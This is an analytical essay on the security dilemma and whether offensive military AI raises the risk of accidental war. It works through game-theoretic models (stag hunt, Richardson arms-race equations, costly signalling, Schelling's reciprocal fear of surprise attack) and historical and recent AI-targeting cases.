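# The security dilemma in military AI: does building offensive AI to deter rivals raise the risk of accidental war?

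## Security dilemma, deterrence and offensive AI: the terms and the claim

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe, even if neither wants war. The idea dates from the early nuclear age, and international relations scholars have since used it to explain arms races. Writers on military artificial intelligence have taken it up because several states, including the United States and China, are building AI systems that find and attack targets, and say they are doing so to deter rivals. These writers worry that such weapons, though built to prevent war, make an accidental one more likely.

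### Why states have to guess

A government that fears another government has no authority above both of them to turn to, as a person who fears a neighbour can turn to the police. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the standard analysis of the subject, starts from that absence. So does *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950), by John Herz, the political scientist who named the dilemma. Herz described groups that live side by side "without being organized into a higher unity". Each has to worry about being attacked, subjected or annihilated, so each gathers power to escape the power of the rest. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives everyone more reason to worry. Herz called this a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation". He thought it was as old as human society and saw the stand-off between two blocs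 with atom bombs as its most extreme form.

The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea in *History and Human Relations* (1951), but he stressed a failure of imagination, whereas Herz stressed the structure in which groups live. People know that their own intentions are peaceful, but they cannot enter into the "counter-fear" of the other side, which does not know this. Butterfield called this the "irreducible dilemma" (Booth and Wheeler, 2008, *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*). He saw no prospect that leaders would overcome this mutual suspicion, which he named "Hobbesian fear", but Herz disagreed (Wheeler, 2008, *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*). If Herz was right, governments that understand the dilemma can soften it, but if Butterfield was right, talks and assurances between rivals will do little.

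Booth and Wheeler give two reasons why states have to guess at each other's intentions. The first is that weapons are ambiguous, because defensive weapons can also support an attack. Russian and Chinese planners, for example, have seen American missile defences as a way for the United States to strike first and then intercept whatever missiles its enemy had left. The second is that no government can be sure what another's leaders are thinking, and governments make this harder by keeping secrets and sometimes lying. Even if a government could reliably read a rival's current intentions, new leaders with different intentions could inherit the same weapons. Measures other than arms can also trigger the dilemma. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022) lists alerts and new alliances among the steps that one state takes for safety and another finds alarming.

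Leaders therefore have to decide what a rival's new weapons are for, and then how to respond. If they are wrongly suspicious they create hostility that nobody wanted, and if they are wrongly trusting they leave their country open to coercion. In the mid-1930s the British government could not yet be sure that Hitler's Germany was an aggressor. It did not know whether to confront German rearmament, and perhaps inflame German nationalism, or to accept it and risk falling behind. Booth and Wheeler say that once leaders conclude that a rival is a definite threat, the security dilemma is over and the leaders face a strategic challenge. Their conclusion may still be wrong, and if they then arm against a rival who wanted only safety, they create the hostility they feared.

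A spiral occurs when each side responds to the other's last step and fear grows with every round. *What Everyone Should Know About the 'Security Dilemma'* (Current Affairs, 2024) quotes the political scientist Shiping Tang, who explains that good intentions do not stop the spiral because even a force built mainly for defence has some capacity to attack, and a rival who plans for the worst has to take that capacity into account.

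### Deterrence and the ways a war can start

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to be punished or to fail. Threatening to destroy an attacker's cities is deterrence by punishment. A state can also practise deterrence by denial, for example by mining its beaches and defending them with interceptors so that the attacker expects an invasion to fail. AI weapons can serve either purpose. Several thousand cheap drones stationed along a coast would block a landing, while a cyber weapon ready to black out the enemy's capital would punish one.

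Between nuclear powers, deterrence by punishment depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers provide it as long as an attacker cannot find them all. If that changed, the attacker might gain a large first-strike advantage, which is how much better a state fares in a war if it strikes first than if its enemy does. The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, given the technology and geography of the time.

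An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up their forces in response to one another. States also buy weapons for other reasons, such as replacing worn-out equipment or keeping factories open, and outsiders can find it hard to tell these purchases from an arms race. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) says that one of the unsettled questions about the AI competition is whether it is an arms race or ordinary modernisation.

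Fear can lead a state to start a pre-emptive or a preventive war, terms that people often use interchangeably. In a pre-emptive war, a state strikes because it thinks an attack is imminent, as Israel did against Egyptian airfields in June 1967. In a preventive war, it strikes because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Thucydides, writing in the fifth century BCE, attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to a preventive motive, Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power.

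It also matters how far anyone intended the resulting war. An accidental war starts from a technical fault, a false warning or an unauthorised act. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), citing CNN, reports that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in 2026 because an analyst's chatbot had misidentified its cargo. Had they gone ahead, the incident could have led to an accidental war. Inadvertent escalation happens when deliberate acts lead to a wider or more violent conflict than those who ordered them intended. In the autumn of 1950, for example, American-led forces advanced through North Korea to finish a war they were winning, and found themselves at war with China. A deliberate war is one that a government chooses, such as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

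A borderline case is a war that starts when a government orders a strike because its sensors wrongly report incoming missiles. The government chose to strike, but the war is accidental by the definition above because it would not have happened without the false report.

AI could also make deliberate war more likely. The Brookings commentary *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* describes aggressors who persuaded themselves that a new technology would bring a quick victory, such as Germany with its railways in 1914 and the United States with precision weapons in 2003. A government that believed it had a lead in AI might make the same mistake. This is a serious danger, but evidence for it does not support the claim that wars will start by accident.

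### What counts as offensive AI

Offensive AI is AI used to find, select or attack targets, physical or digital, or to plan such attacks. This definition excludes much military AI, such as software that schedules aircraft maintenance or translates documents. It also excludes the race to build AI that surpasses humans in general, which is the subject of some of the literature on AI and war. The boundary is blurry in practice, since the same image classifier can sort satellite photographs for a harbour authority or for a military team choosing targets. Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that AI is an enabling technology, which armed forces build into tanks, submarines, command centres and supply systems, and that commercial firms develop most of it.

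The most familiar items in a national programme are autonomous weapons, meaning drones, vehicles and vessels that can detect a target and manoeuvre towards it without a person steering. A swarm is a large group of these weapons that coordinates its own movements. Meserole described a Chinese navy demonstration with more than 50 drones and suggested that such public displays could even calm a rival by showing something of how the weapons might work in battle.

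AI for target selection and decision support is more closely involved in command. It ranks possible targets, summarises intelligence or proposes courses of action, but it fires no weapons, and officers decide what to do with the results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, cites Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants, as a case in which humans set the thresholds and the system automated the rest. Early press accounts differed slightly, reporting that officers still approved each name, often within seconds. Militaries now use language models for this work too. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that AI-enabled targeting helped with the bombing of several sites in Caracas during the American operation to capture Nicolás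 Maduro. Anthropic, which makes Claude, would not comment on any specific operation.

AI cyber operations use models to find weaknesses in an adversary's computer networks and break in. These operations bear on accidental war mainly because of what the networks control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that an adversary's AI could threaten nuclear command and control. They add that a state might enter a confrontation overconfident in its systems because it did not know an intruder had already compromised them.

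The last item is AI that tracks a rival's nuclear forces. It may consist only of sensors and software that sift their data, but it belongs with offensive AI because it could expose the submarines and mobile launchers on which retaliation depends. How close anyone is to this is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear such tracking, but also the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat it even if a superintelligent system ran the search. The Chinese firm MizarVision already advertises similar tracking of conventional forces. It says on its website that it located American weapons in the Middle East before the 2026 war with Iran and can follow the transport of American medium-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific in real time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the firm does not disclose where its data come from.

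All of these systems involve people at some point, so automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is relevant to each. It includes acting on a wrong alert and overlooking a danger because the machine raised no alert. Requiring a human to approve every strike offers less protection than it seems to if the human almost always agrees with the machine.

### The deterrence paradox

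A threat deters only if the other side believes it, and that belief depends on preparation. A state can keep its forces on alert, shorten the time between warning and response, and authorize local commanders or machines to fire if headquarters falls silent. These steps make it harder for an attacker to hope to win without suffering retaliation, but they also leave less chance to discover that a warning was false. The deterrence paradox, as it applies to military AI, is that the readiness, speed and delegated authority that make a threat credible also make it more likely that someone will carry it out by mistake. The Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation even after an attack had killed the leadership, shows how far a state may take such preparations. Rendall and colleagues treat it as a precedent for handing launch decisions to AI.

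The term "deterrence paradox" has no single standard meaning, and several related ideas have similar names. Booth and Wheeler use "security paradox" for the outcome in which states that seek only safety provoke tension and end up less safe, which requires that peaceful intentions be misread. The deterrence paradox can arise without such a misreading, because a state that faces a real aggressor, and is right to arm against it, still runs the risk that its own alert forces will act on an error.

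Philosophers use the term "paradoxes of deterrence" for a different problem, about the morality of intentions. In the 1970s and 1980s, Gregory Kavka and others asked whether it can be right to intend what it would be wrong to do. A leader may think that killing millions in revenge would be monstrous, but that sincerely intending to do so keeps the peace. This puzzle would remain even if every warning system worked perfectly.

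In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use deterrence in a sense closer to the one needed for military AI. They examine a proposal that states should deter one another from rushing towards superhuman AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They argue that the threat works only if it carries a real danger of escalation, and that there is always someone who has not been informed. They could not determine whether such a regime or an unrestrained race would carry the higher risk of nuclear escalation.

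### The claim in five links

Put together, the argument that offensive AI raises the risk of accidental war has five links.

1. A state builds offensive AI to deter. It expects that a rival who faces faster and more numerous weapons will think better of attacking.
2. A rival reads this as a threat and builds too. AI may make the misreading worse, because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, nobody can count it as one counts planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise.
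3. The resulting forces reward striking first. This needs an advantage for the attacker, or at least a belief in one; Rendall and colleagues think that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick on the trigger.
4. Time to decide and human checks shrink. Each side speeds up its forces because it fears that the other's will be faster, and people either leave the loop or stay in it with only seconds to think.
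5. An error or misread event starts fighting. The cause might be a software fault, a false identification, or an accident that each side takes for an attack.

If all five links had to hold, and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the whole argument would have about a one in three chance of holding (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That test is somewhat too harsh, because an error can start fighting between states that never raced. The earlier links add more weapons, more fear and more willingness to act on a doubtful warning. Still, a chain of claims can be weak overall even when each one sounds likely. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* accepts a narrow version of the claim, but makes it depend on whether racing ends in war or in stable deterrence, and on an offence-defence balance that, on current evidence, may favour defence.

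The claim also concerns only accidental war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state's AI weapons cut the yearly chance of a deliberate attack on it from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but raised the yearly chance of an accidental war from 0.5 per cent to 1 per cent. The claim would be true, but the state would still be safer, because its total yearly risk of war would fall from about 2.5 per cent to about 2 per cent. Supporters of building offensive AI can therefore accept much of the argument and still dispute how large the two effects are.

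No single kind of evidence covers every link in the claim. Government documents can show what states are building and whether those states cite a rival's programme as the reason, but a government will call its weapons a deterrent whatever their purpose. Formal theory can establish whether two states that want only safety would arm against each other, and when striking first would be an advantage, but only under assumptions that may not fit drones or cyber weapons. Past arms races give some evidence of how often rivals respond to a buildup by arming themselves and how often war follows, but none of those races involved AI weapons.

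Nuclear false alarms are the best historical evidence on shrinking decision time and failing checks. None of them ended in nuclear war, so a reader has to judge how close each one came. Wargames and surveys can test how people interpret a rival's moves and how much they trust a machine, but nothing real is at stake for the participants. Experiments with language models in simulated crises test only what the models recommend when asked for military advice, and the results bear on war only to the extent that commanders ask for such advice and listen to it. Incidents with automated systems in actual use are the most direct evidence that errors kill people or bring forces close to a clash, but there are few of them, and armed forces keep many of the details secret.

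## Theory: why states that want only safety arm against each other

In the argument's first two links, a state builds offensive AI to deter a rival, and the rival reads this as a threat and builds its own. The same thing can happen with any weapon. Before 1914, Britain kept a large navy to protect its shipping. When Germany began to build one too, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis judges the British position half correct. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British often forgot that their own ships could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel. Theorists have asked whether two peaceful, clear-thinking governments could still end up in such a race, and what decides whether they do.

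### The stag hunt

The simplest model comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. If a group of hunters all stay at their posts, they will trap a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, that hunter gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Jervis applied the story to states, treating a decision not to arm as the equivalent of staying at one's post. The numbers below represent what one state gets from each combination of choices. They are invented, but they follow his ranking of the outcomes.

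| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **State arms** | 3 | 2 |

The state and its rival both like mutual restraint best. The state values mutual restraint at 4, arming while the rival holds back at 3, both arming at 2, and holding back while the rival arms at 0. If p is the probability that the rival will hold back, holding back is worth 4p on average and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better only if p is above 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to hold back will therefore arm, even though it wants no advantage over anyone, because arming is worth 2.6 and holding back 2.4.

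The rival is making the same calculation. A government may be 90 per cent sure that its rival is peaceful, but only 70 per cent sure that a peaceful rival trusts it enough to hold back. The chance that the rival holds back is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent, which is too low for the government to hold back itself. Voicing these suspicions can make matters worse, because it gives the rival a reason to expect the government to arm.

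Jervis thought that the dilemma depends most on how much a state loses if it is exploited, which here is the payoff from holding back alone. If that payoff is −4 instead of 0, because an unarmed state might lose its independence, holding back is worth 4p − 4(1 − p) and is the better choice only if p exceeds 6/7, or about 86 per cent. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, as an island, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers on every side and would have been in grave danger by then, so it insisted on a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs.

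If arming alone were worth 5, the state would do better to arm whether or not its rival did, even if it trusted its rival completely. This game is the prisoner's dilemma, and it describes a government that wants to exploit its rival. Much of the later argument is about which of the two games states are in, and whether they can find out.

Officials have ranked outcomes this way. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a "defensive advantage", but if only Russia did, Russia would gain an "offensive advantage". If both built, they would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum favoured building and never mentioned the possibility of neither side doing so.

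### Attack, defence and telling them apart

The stag hunt shows that peaceful states can arm against each other, but not how often they will. Jervis argued that this depends on two variables. The first is the offence-defence balance, or whether attack or defence has the advantage. For arms races, the relevant measure is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Whether existing forces favour striking first matters more once a crisis has begun. The second variable is whether observers can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Together, the two variables produce four situations.

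| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and attacking is the best way to keep what they have. | A milder dilemma. New arms add more to a state's own safety than they take from its rival's. |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed. Peaceful states can buy different arms from aggressors and get some warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and an aggressor who buys them gives the plan away. |

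Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to the milder dilemma, because defending is usually easier than attacking, but the armies that support a fortress can also be used to attack. Europe before 1914 looked more like the doubly dangerous case. Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded leaders that the attacker would win, so they raced to arm and then to mobilise. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis argues that if governments had understood this, Europe in the first decade of the twentieth century would have been doubly stable. He also writes that for most of the decades before the war nobody could have sorted European arms into offensive and defensive, which complicates the example. Still, it shows that states can start an arms race because they wrongly believe their weapons favour the attacker.

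Nuclear missiles show how offensive and defensive arms can look different. One side's land-based missiles can destroy the other's in their silos, so each new missile gives the rival a reason to build more. Submarine-launched missiles are of little use against other submarines, so each side can build as many as it likes without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. A state that wants to show it has no plans for a first strike can choose not to build anti-submarine forces.

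Critics have long objected that nobody can sort weapons in this way. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who took part in disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive. Fortifications can serve an aggressor too. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of central Europe would see that France could not help them. A peaceful state may also need to be able to attack, for instance if it has promised to defend a distant ally.

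Jervis accepts most of this but thinks the critics conclude too much from it. Forts and fixed guns cannot occupy territory, and neither could the broad railway gauge that Russia adopted to hinder invaders. For more mobile weapons, he compares how much each side needs them. France could have used tanks to stop the German invasion of 1940, but it would not have needed them if Germany had had none. Germany needed tanks whether or not France had them, because it had no other way through the French lines. In a 1998 reply to the critics, Chaim Kaufmann and Charles Glaser, an American political scientist who has done much to refine Jervis's theory, argued that analysts can measure the balance without classifying individual weapons as offensive or defensive. Analysts can instead compare what an attacker must spend to take territory with what the defender must spend to hold it.

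That reply works for only one of the two variables. An analyst might be able to estimate whether drones as a whole favour the attacker, which is still an open question, but a government still would not know whether the drones across the border are there to invade or to repel an invasion. Many AI weapons are mobile and work equally well on either side of a border, so on this variable they belong in the upper row of the table.

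### When an arms race settles

Jervis explains in words why a race between two frightened states need not go on for ever. If defence is cheaper than attack, each side can restore its safety with a smaller step than the one that alarmed it, and the steps shrink until they stop. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, had put the process into equations between the wars:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

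dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' stocks of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those stocks change. The term ky stands for fear, and means that the first state adds k units of arms a year for every unit its rival has. The term −ax stands for the burden of arms, in money and public weariness, which grows with the state's own stock. The constant g stands for grievance or ambition. It is what the state would add even if its rival had no arms, and goodwill would make it negative. The letters l, b and h are the second state's equivalents of k, a and g.

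Suppose a and b are both 2, k and l are both 1, and g and h are both 10. The race settles when each state has 10 units, because each year fear adds 10 units to each stock, grievance adds another 10, and the burden takes away 20. If a scare pushes both states up to 20 units, fear and grievance together add 30 but the burden takes away 40, so both stocks shrink.

Now let a and b each be 1, and k and l each be 2, so that the burden weighs less and the fear more. When each side has 10 units, fear adds 20 a year, grievance adds 10 and the burden takes away 10, so each stock grows by 20 a year. At 100 units, each stock grows by 110 a year. The equations put no limit on this growth, so something outside them has to end it, whether bankruptcy, agreement or war.

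The race settles only if ab is greater than kl. In the calm example ab is 4 and kl is 1, and in the runaway example ab is 1 and kl is 4. To see why this matters, suppose the rival adds one unit and keeps it. The first state eventually adds k/a units in response, and the rival answers each of those with l/b units. Each round therefore multiplies the original step by (k/a) × (l/b). This product is a quarter in the calm example, so the steps shrink, and four in the runaway example, so they grow. Because only the product matters, a calm state can settle a race with a nervous one. If one state answers each unit with three and the other with a quarter of a unit, the product is three-quarters and the race still ends, though the nervous state ends up with far more arms.

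Jervis thought Richardson's theory fitted the years before 1914 well, because states then adjusted their defence budgets sharply in response to one another's. The equations are harder to apply to AI, because x and y have to be quantities and software is difficult to count. They also describe states that react by reflex, and Richardson himself said they showed what people would do if they did not stop to think.

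### How a small doubt can spread

In the stag hunt, two governments that know each other's preferences have every reason to settle on mutual restraint. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show that reasoning may not lead them to restraint if each is only almost sure that the other is peaceful.

In the model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to buy a new weapon. Buying has a cost, c, which covers money, politics and conscience, and each government knows only its own. A government that goes without while its rival buys suffers a loss, d, which is larger than any possible cost, so every government would rather buy than be left behind. A government that buys alone makes a small gain, μ. If its cost is below μ, it will buy no matter what it expects its rival to do, and each government has to fear that its rival is of this type.

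Suppose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, d is 20 and μ is 0.1. Only 1 per cent of possible governments are then aggressive. But a government whose cost is just above μ will not accept even a 1 per cent risk of losing 20, so it buys as well. That raises the share of buyers to about 3 per cent, which leads governments with slightly higher costs to buy too. The share rises to 7, 15, 31 and 62 per cent, and then to everyone. The governments reason through all these steps before either has bought anything. Both are then certain to arm, even though each is 99 per cent likely to be peaceful.

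The fear does not always spread so far. Let F(c) be the probability that a government's cost is c or lower. Baliga and Sjöström prove that everyone is bound to arm, however small μ is, if F(c) × d is at least as large as c at every level of cost. This means that enough governments must have costs at or below each level to frighten those just above it. If 99 per cent of governments had costs between 8 and 10, none of these would arm unless it thought its rival at least about 40 per cent likely to arm, so the fear would not spread beyond the aggressive 1 per cent. The two governments might still arm, since each would if it expected the other to, but they would not be bound to. The fear also cannot spread if the preferences of even one of the two governments are common knowledge, so openness by one side can do some good even if the other stays secretive.

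Talks can also change the outcome, even though every government in the model wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to profess peace whatever its intentions. Baliga and Sjöström found a pattern of behaviour in which messages still carry information. Ordinary governments send a conciliatory message, and aggressive ones copy them to catch their rivals unarmed. Governments that are fairly tough but not aggressive send a hawkish message, because they care most about matching what the rival does and the message tells them what to expect. If both governments send it, both hold back, but if only one does, both arm. With the fairly tough governments identified, only ordinary and aggressive ones send conciliatory messages, so fear of the aggressive few no longer spreads through the fairly tough to the ordinary majority. If aggressive governments are rare enough, the probability of an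 arms race falls from one to almost zero.

This result shows only that talk can help. The same game always has outcomes in which both sides ignore it, and the historical record that Baliga and Sjöström describe is mixed. Churchill proposed a pause in naval building for 1913, and Germany refused. In 1935 Hitler signed an agreement limiting his fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, with no intention of keeping it. The United States and the Soviet Union did keep the test ban treaty they signed in 1963. Baliga and Sjöström add that talk does not help when the underlying problem is a faulty warning system, so it may help with the second link of the argument but not the fifth.

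### Whom the build-up is for

In all these models both states are probably peaceful, but a government that builds weapons to deter usually has an aggressive rival in mind. Jervis described both cases in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In what he called the spiral model, the rival arms because it is frightened, and the first state mistakes this for hostility. In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor who sees concessions as weakness, so restraint invites an attack, while a build-up persuades the rival that an attack would fail. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a government in either model helps to cause a war because it wrongly expects its policy to make the other side comply, but the mistaken policy is toughness in the spiral model and appeasement in the deterrence model.

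The same build-up can deter one rival and provoke another to arm. If a state stations thousands of attack drones beside a disputed strait, a government that was planning a landing may call it off. A government that was only worried about its own coast will probably buy attack drones too, because it now feels threatened. The state that stations the drones may not know which kind of government it faces.

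The technology may matter as well as the rival's motives. In the bargaining game in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019), toughness by one side makes the other tougher if the losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes the other side more inclined to give way. If this is right, weapons that reduce the losses from fighting and reward speed make the spiral model more likely to apply, even if nobody's intentions have changed.

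Governments sometimes try to judge a rival's motives from the size of its forces. When Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain in January 1939 that Hitler was arming for defence, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it would want more arms. He was right about Hitler, but Jervis warns that such inferences often go wrong because states underestimate how threatening they look to others, and so mistake a frightened response for aggression.

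That suggests that spirals come from poor judgement, which better-informed leaders could correct. Another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare uses the term "spiral model" only for conflicts that misperception feeds, and treats those that come from competition for security as "tragic spirals". *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, showed that tragic spirals do not depend on bias. It analysed an arms race between states that do not know each other's aims, and found that a rational state becomes more afraid when its rival builds up. An aggressive state is more likely to build than a peaceful one, so new weapons are a sound reason for suspicion, even when the builder happens to be peaceful.

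### Learning to trust through costly signals

Restraint can be evidence of good intentions if it requires giving up more than an aggressor would accept. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. His example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million men without waiting for the West to match the cut. A leader who planned to expand would have given up far more by such a cut than one who did not.

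Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present a version of Kydd's model in which two states meet twice. A peaceful state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other, while for a hostile state these payoffs are reversed. Either type gets −1 if the other exploits it and 0 if neither cooperates. If each state thinks the other is only one-third likely to be peaceful, and the stakes are the same in both meetings, a peaceful state that cooperates in the first meeting can expect 0 from that meeting. But if its partner is also peaceful, both will cooperate in the second, which raises its expected total to 2/3. If it refuses to cooperate, it can expect only 1/3. A hostile state can expect 2/3 from refusing and 1/3 from pretending to be peaceful. Peaceful states therefore cooperate in the first meeting and hostile ones do not, so each state knows the other's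 type before the second.

This works only if the stakes of the first meeting are neither too low nor too high. If they are too low, hostile states will also cooperate to set up a bigger betrayal later, and if they are too high, peaceful states will not dare to cooperate. Kydd's most optimistic claim is that suitable stakes exist however little the two sides trust each other. That is true with these payoffs, but the range of suitable stakes becomes very narrow when trust is low. When trust is one-third, the first meeting can matter between two-thirds and twice as much as the second. When trust is one-tenth, it has to matter between 20 and 25 per cent as much, and a government would need luck to find a gesture of that size.

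Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them Purdue University undergraduates, who played for real money in randomly matched pairs. The signals worked as Kydd had described. Peaceful players sent under 60 per cent of the cooperative signals when the first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85 per cent when they were highest, and pairs of peaceful players cooperated most often after intermediate stakes. But they cooperated much less than they should have. When initial trust was low, 60 to 80 per cent of peaceful pairs ended in conflict even at intermediate stakes. This happened although Yoder and Haynes had deliberately chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, and although the players knew the exact odds that a partner was hostile, which no government does. Students playing for a dollar a round are a poor substitute for a cabinet, but the result suggests that costly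 signals reduce mistrust without removing it.

### The realist objections and Glaser's reply

Some scholars think this whole line of work asks the wrong question. John Mearsheimer, the best-known of the "offensive realists", argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that a state can never be confident of another's intentions and has to assume the worst. A state is safest when it is the strongest power around, so states try to gain power at their rivals' expense even if they want only safety. Yoder and Haynes explain why offensive realists expect signals of peaceful intent to fail. A frightened government won't risk a gesture that would leave it open to attack, and an aggressor could safely fake any gesture that wouldn't. On this view, rivals will arm in response to each other's AI weapons whatever either says or does.

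Randall Schweller raised the opposite objection in a 1996 article subtitled "What Security Dilemma?" He argued that if every state wanted only safety, none would have anything to fear. In his view, states arm because some of them are greedy, wanting territory or dominance for its own sake, and the others are right to fear them. If he is right, an AI arms race would be a sign that at least one side is an aggressor, and the sensible response would be to deter that side.

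Mearsheimer's objection strengthens the second link in the argument about AI, because that link would hold between any two great powers, but it leaves little hope of weakening the link. Schweller denies that rivals have misread each other, not that they will build. If he is right, a state that held back from building would be in more danger than one that did not.

Glaser replies to Mearsheimer that arming also carries risks. A state that builds may provoke a peaceful rival into building too and end up less safe, so a government that cares only about its survival will sometimes do better to hold back. Assuming the worst means ignoring evidence about the rival, which a rational government would not do. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Glaser adds that anarchy cannot explain why some rivals race and others do not, because it is always present. Jervis's two variables do change, and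 the prospects for cooperation and the probability of war change with them. Yoder and Haynes agree that Mearsheimer's theory fails as an account of rational states, but they suggest that it may describe how people actually behave, because their players remained mistrustful.

The objection that some states are greedy is harder to answer, because nobody doubts that such states exist. But Schweller's claim that peaceful states have nothing to fear holds only if they can recognise one another. In Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model, even a 1 per cent chance of facing a greedy government can make peaceful ones arm. Glaser also pointed out in a 1992 article that a state can be both greedy and insecure. A build-up may discourage such a state from attacking for gain but also give it a new reason to attack out of fear.

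## Theory: how weapons built to deter can start a war by accident

A government that attacks out of fear believes its rival is about to attack. Two governments can come to believe this of each other even if neither wants a war. The American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), compared them to a householder and a burglar who meet downstairs at night, each holding a gun. Both would like the burglar to leave. But if either thinks the other is about to shoot, or may shoot out of fear, shooting first looks like self-defence.

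Schelling called this problem, when it arises between states, the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It connects the last three links of the argument: the new forces reward striking first, time and human checks shrink, and an error starts the fighting. He and most who followed him were writing about nuclear weapons, but much of the reasoning applies to any weapon that favors the side that uses it first.

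### How much fear is enough

Suppose that peace is worth 0 to a state, a war that it starts is worth −60, and a war that its rival starts is worth −100. These invented numbers describe a state that does not want to fight, since even a successful first strike leaves it worse off than peace. If it thinks the chance of an attack is q, waiting is worth −100q on average, while striking is worth −60 for certain. Striking is better if q is above 60 per cent.

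Now suppose that the state's forces become easier to destroy on the ground, so that a war its rival starts is worth −200. Waiting is then worth −200q, and the threshold falls to 30 per cent. Neither state has become more aggressive, but half as much suspicion is now enough to make the first state attack.

New weapons can lower both sides' threshold for attacking first. A state might build missiles that can destroy its rival's bombers on their runways, perhaps only to deter. The rival would then lose more by waiting and would attack on weaker suspicion. The builder would also lose less in a war it started, say 40 instead of 60, which would lower its own threshold from 60 to 40 per cent.

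Fear of attack need not build on itself between two calculating governments, even if each worries about the other's worry. Schelling found this when he tried to show the opposite mathematically. He gave each state a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, through madness, malfunction or a hidden taste for war, and assumed that both governments knew both chances. In one version, peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking for no good reason, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. Each can see that the other has no reason to attack, so the fear does not grow. If either side's chance rises above 50 per cent, the other attacks at once. The risk of war therefore either stays at the level set by the fixed chances or jumps to certainty.

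Fear spreads in Baliga and Sjöström's model because neither government knows how reluctant the other is. In Schelling's first model, by contrast, both governments know the odds exactly, which is rarely true in a crisis.

### What an alarm means

Governments learn about a possible attack from radars, satellites and intelligence reports, all of which can be wrong. A sensor might catch 99 per cent of attacks and give a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. In quiet times, the chance of an attack on any day might be 1 in 100,000. Over ten million such days there would be 100 attacks, 99 of which would set off the alarm, and about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean only about a 1 per cent chance of a real attack, and a sensible government would wait for more evidence.

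In a crisis, the government may put the daily chance of an attack at 1 in 100. Over 100,000 such days, there would be 99 false alarms and 1,000 attacks, 990 of which would set off the alarm. An alarm from the same sensor now means about a 91 per cent chance of a real attack, well above both thresholds in the earlier example. With a threshold of 60 per cent, an alarm is enough to justify striking once the government thinks the daily chance of attack is above about 1 in 660. With a threshold of 30 per cent, the daily chance only has to be above about 1 in 2,300.

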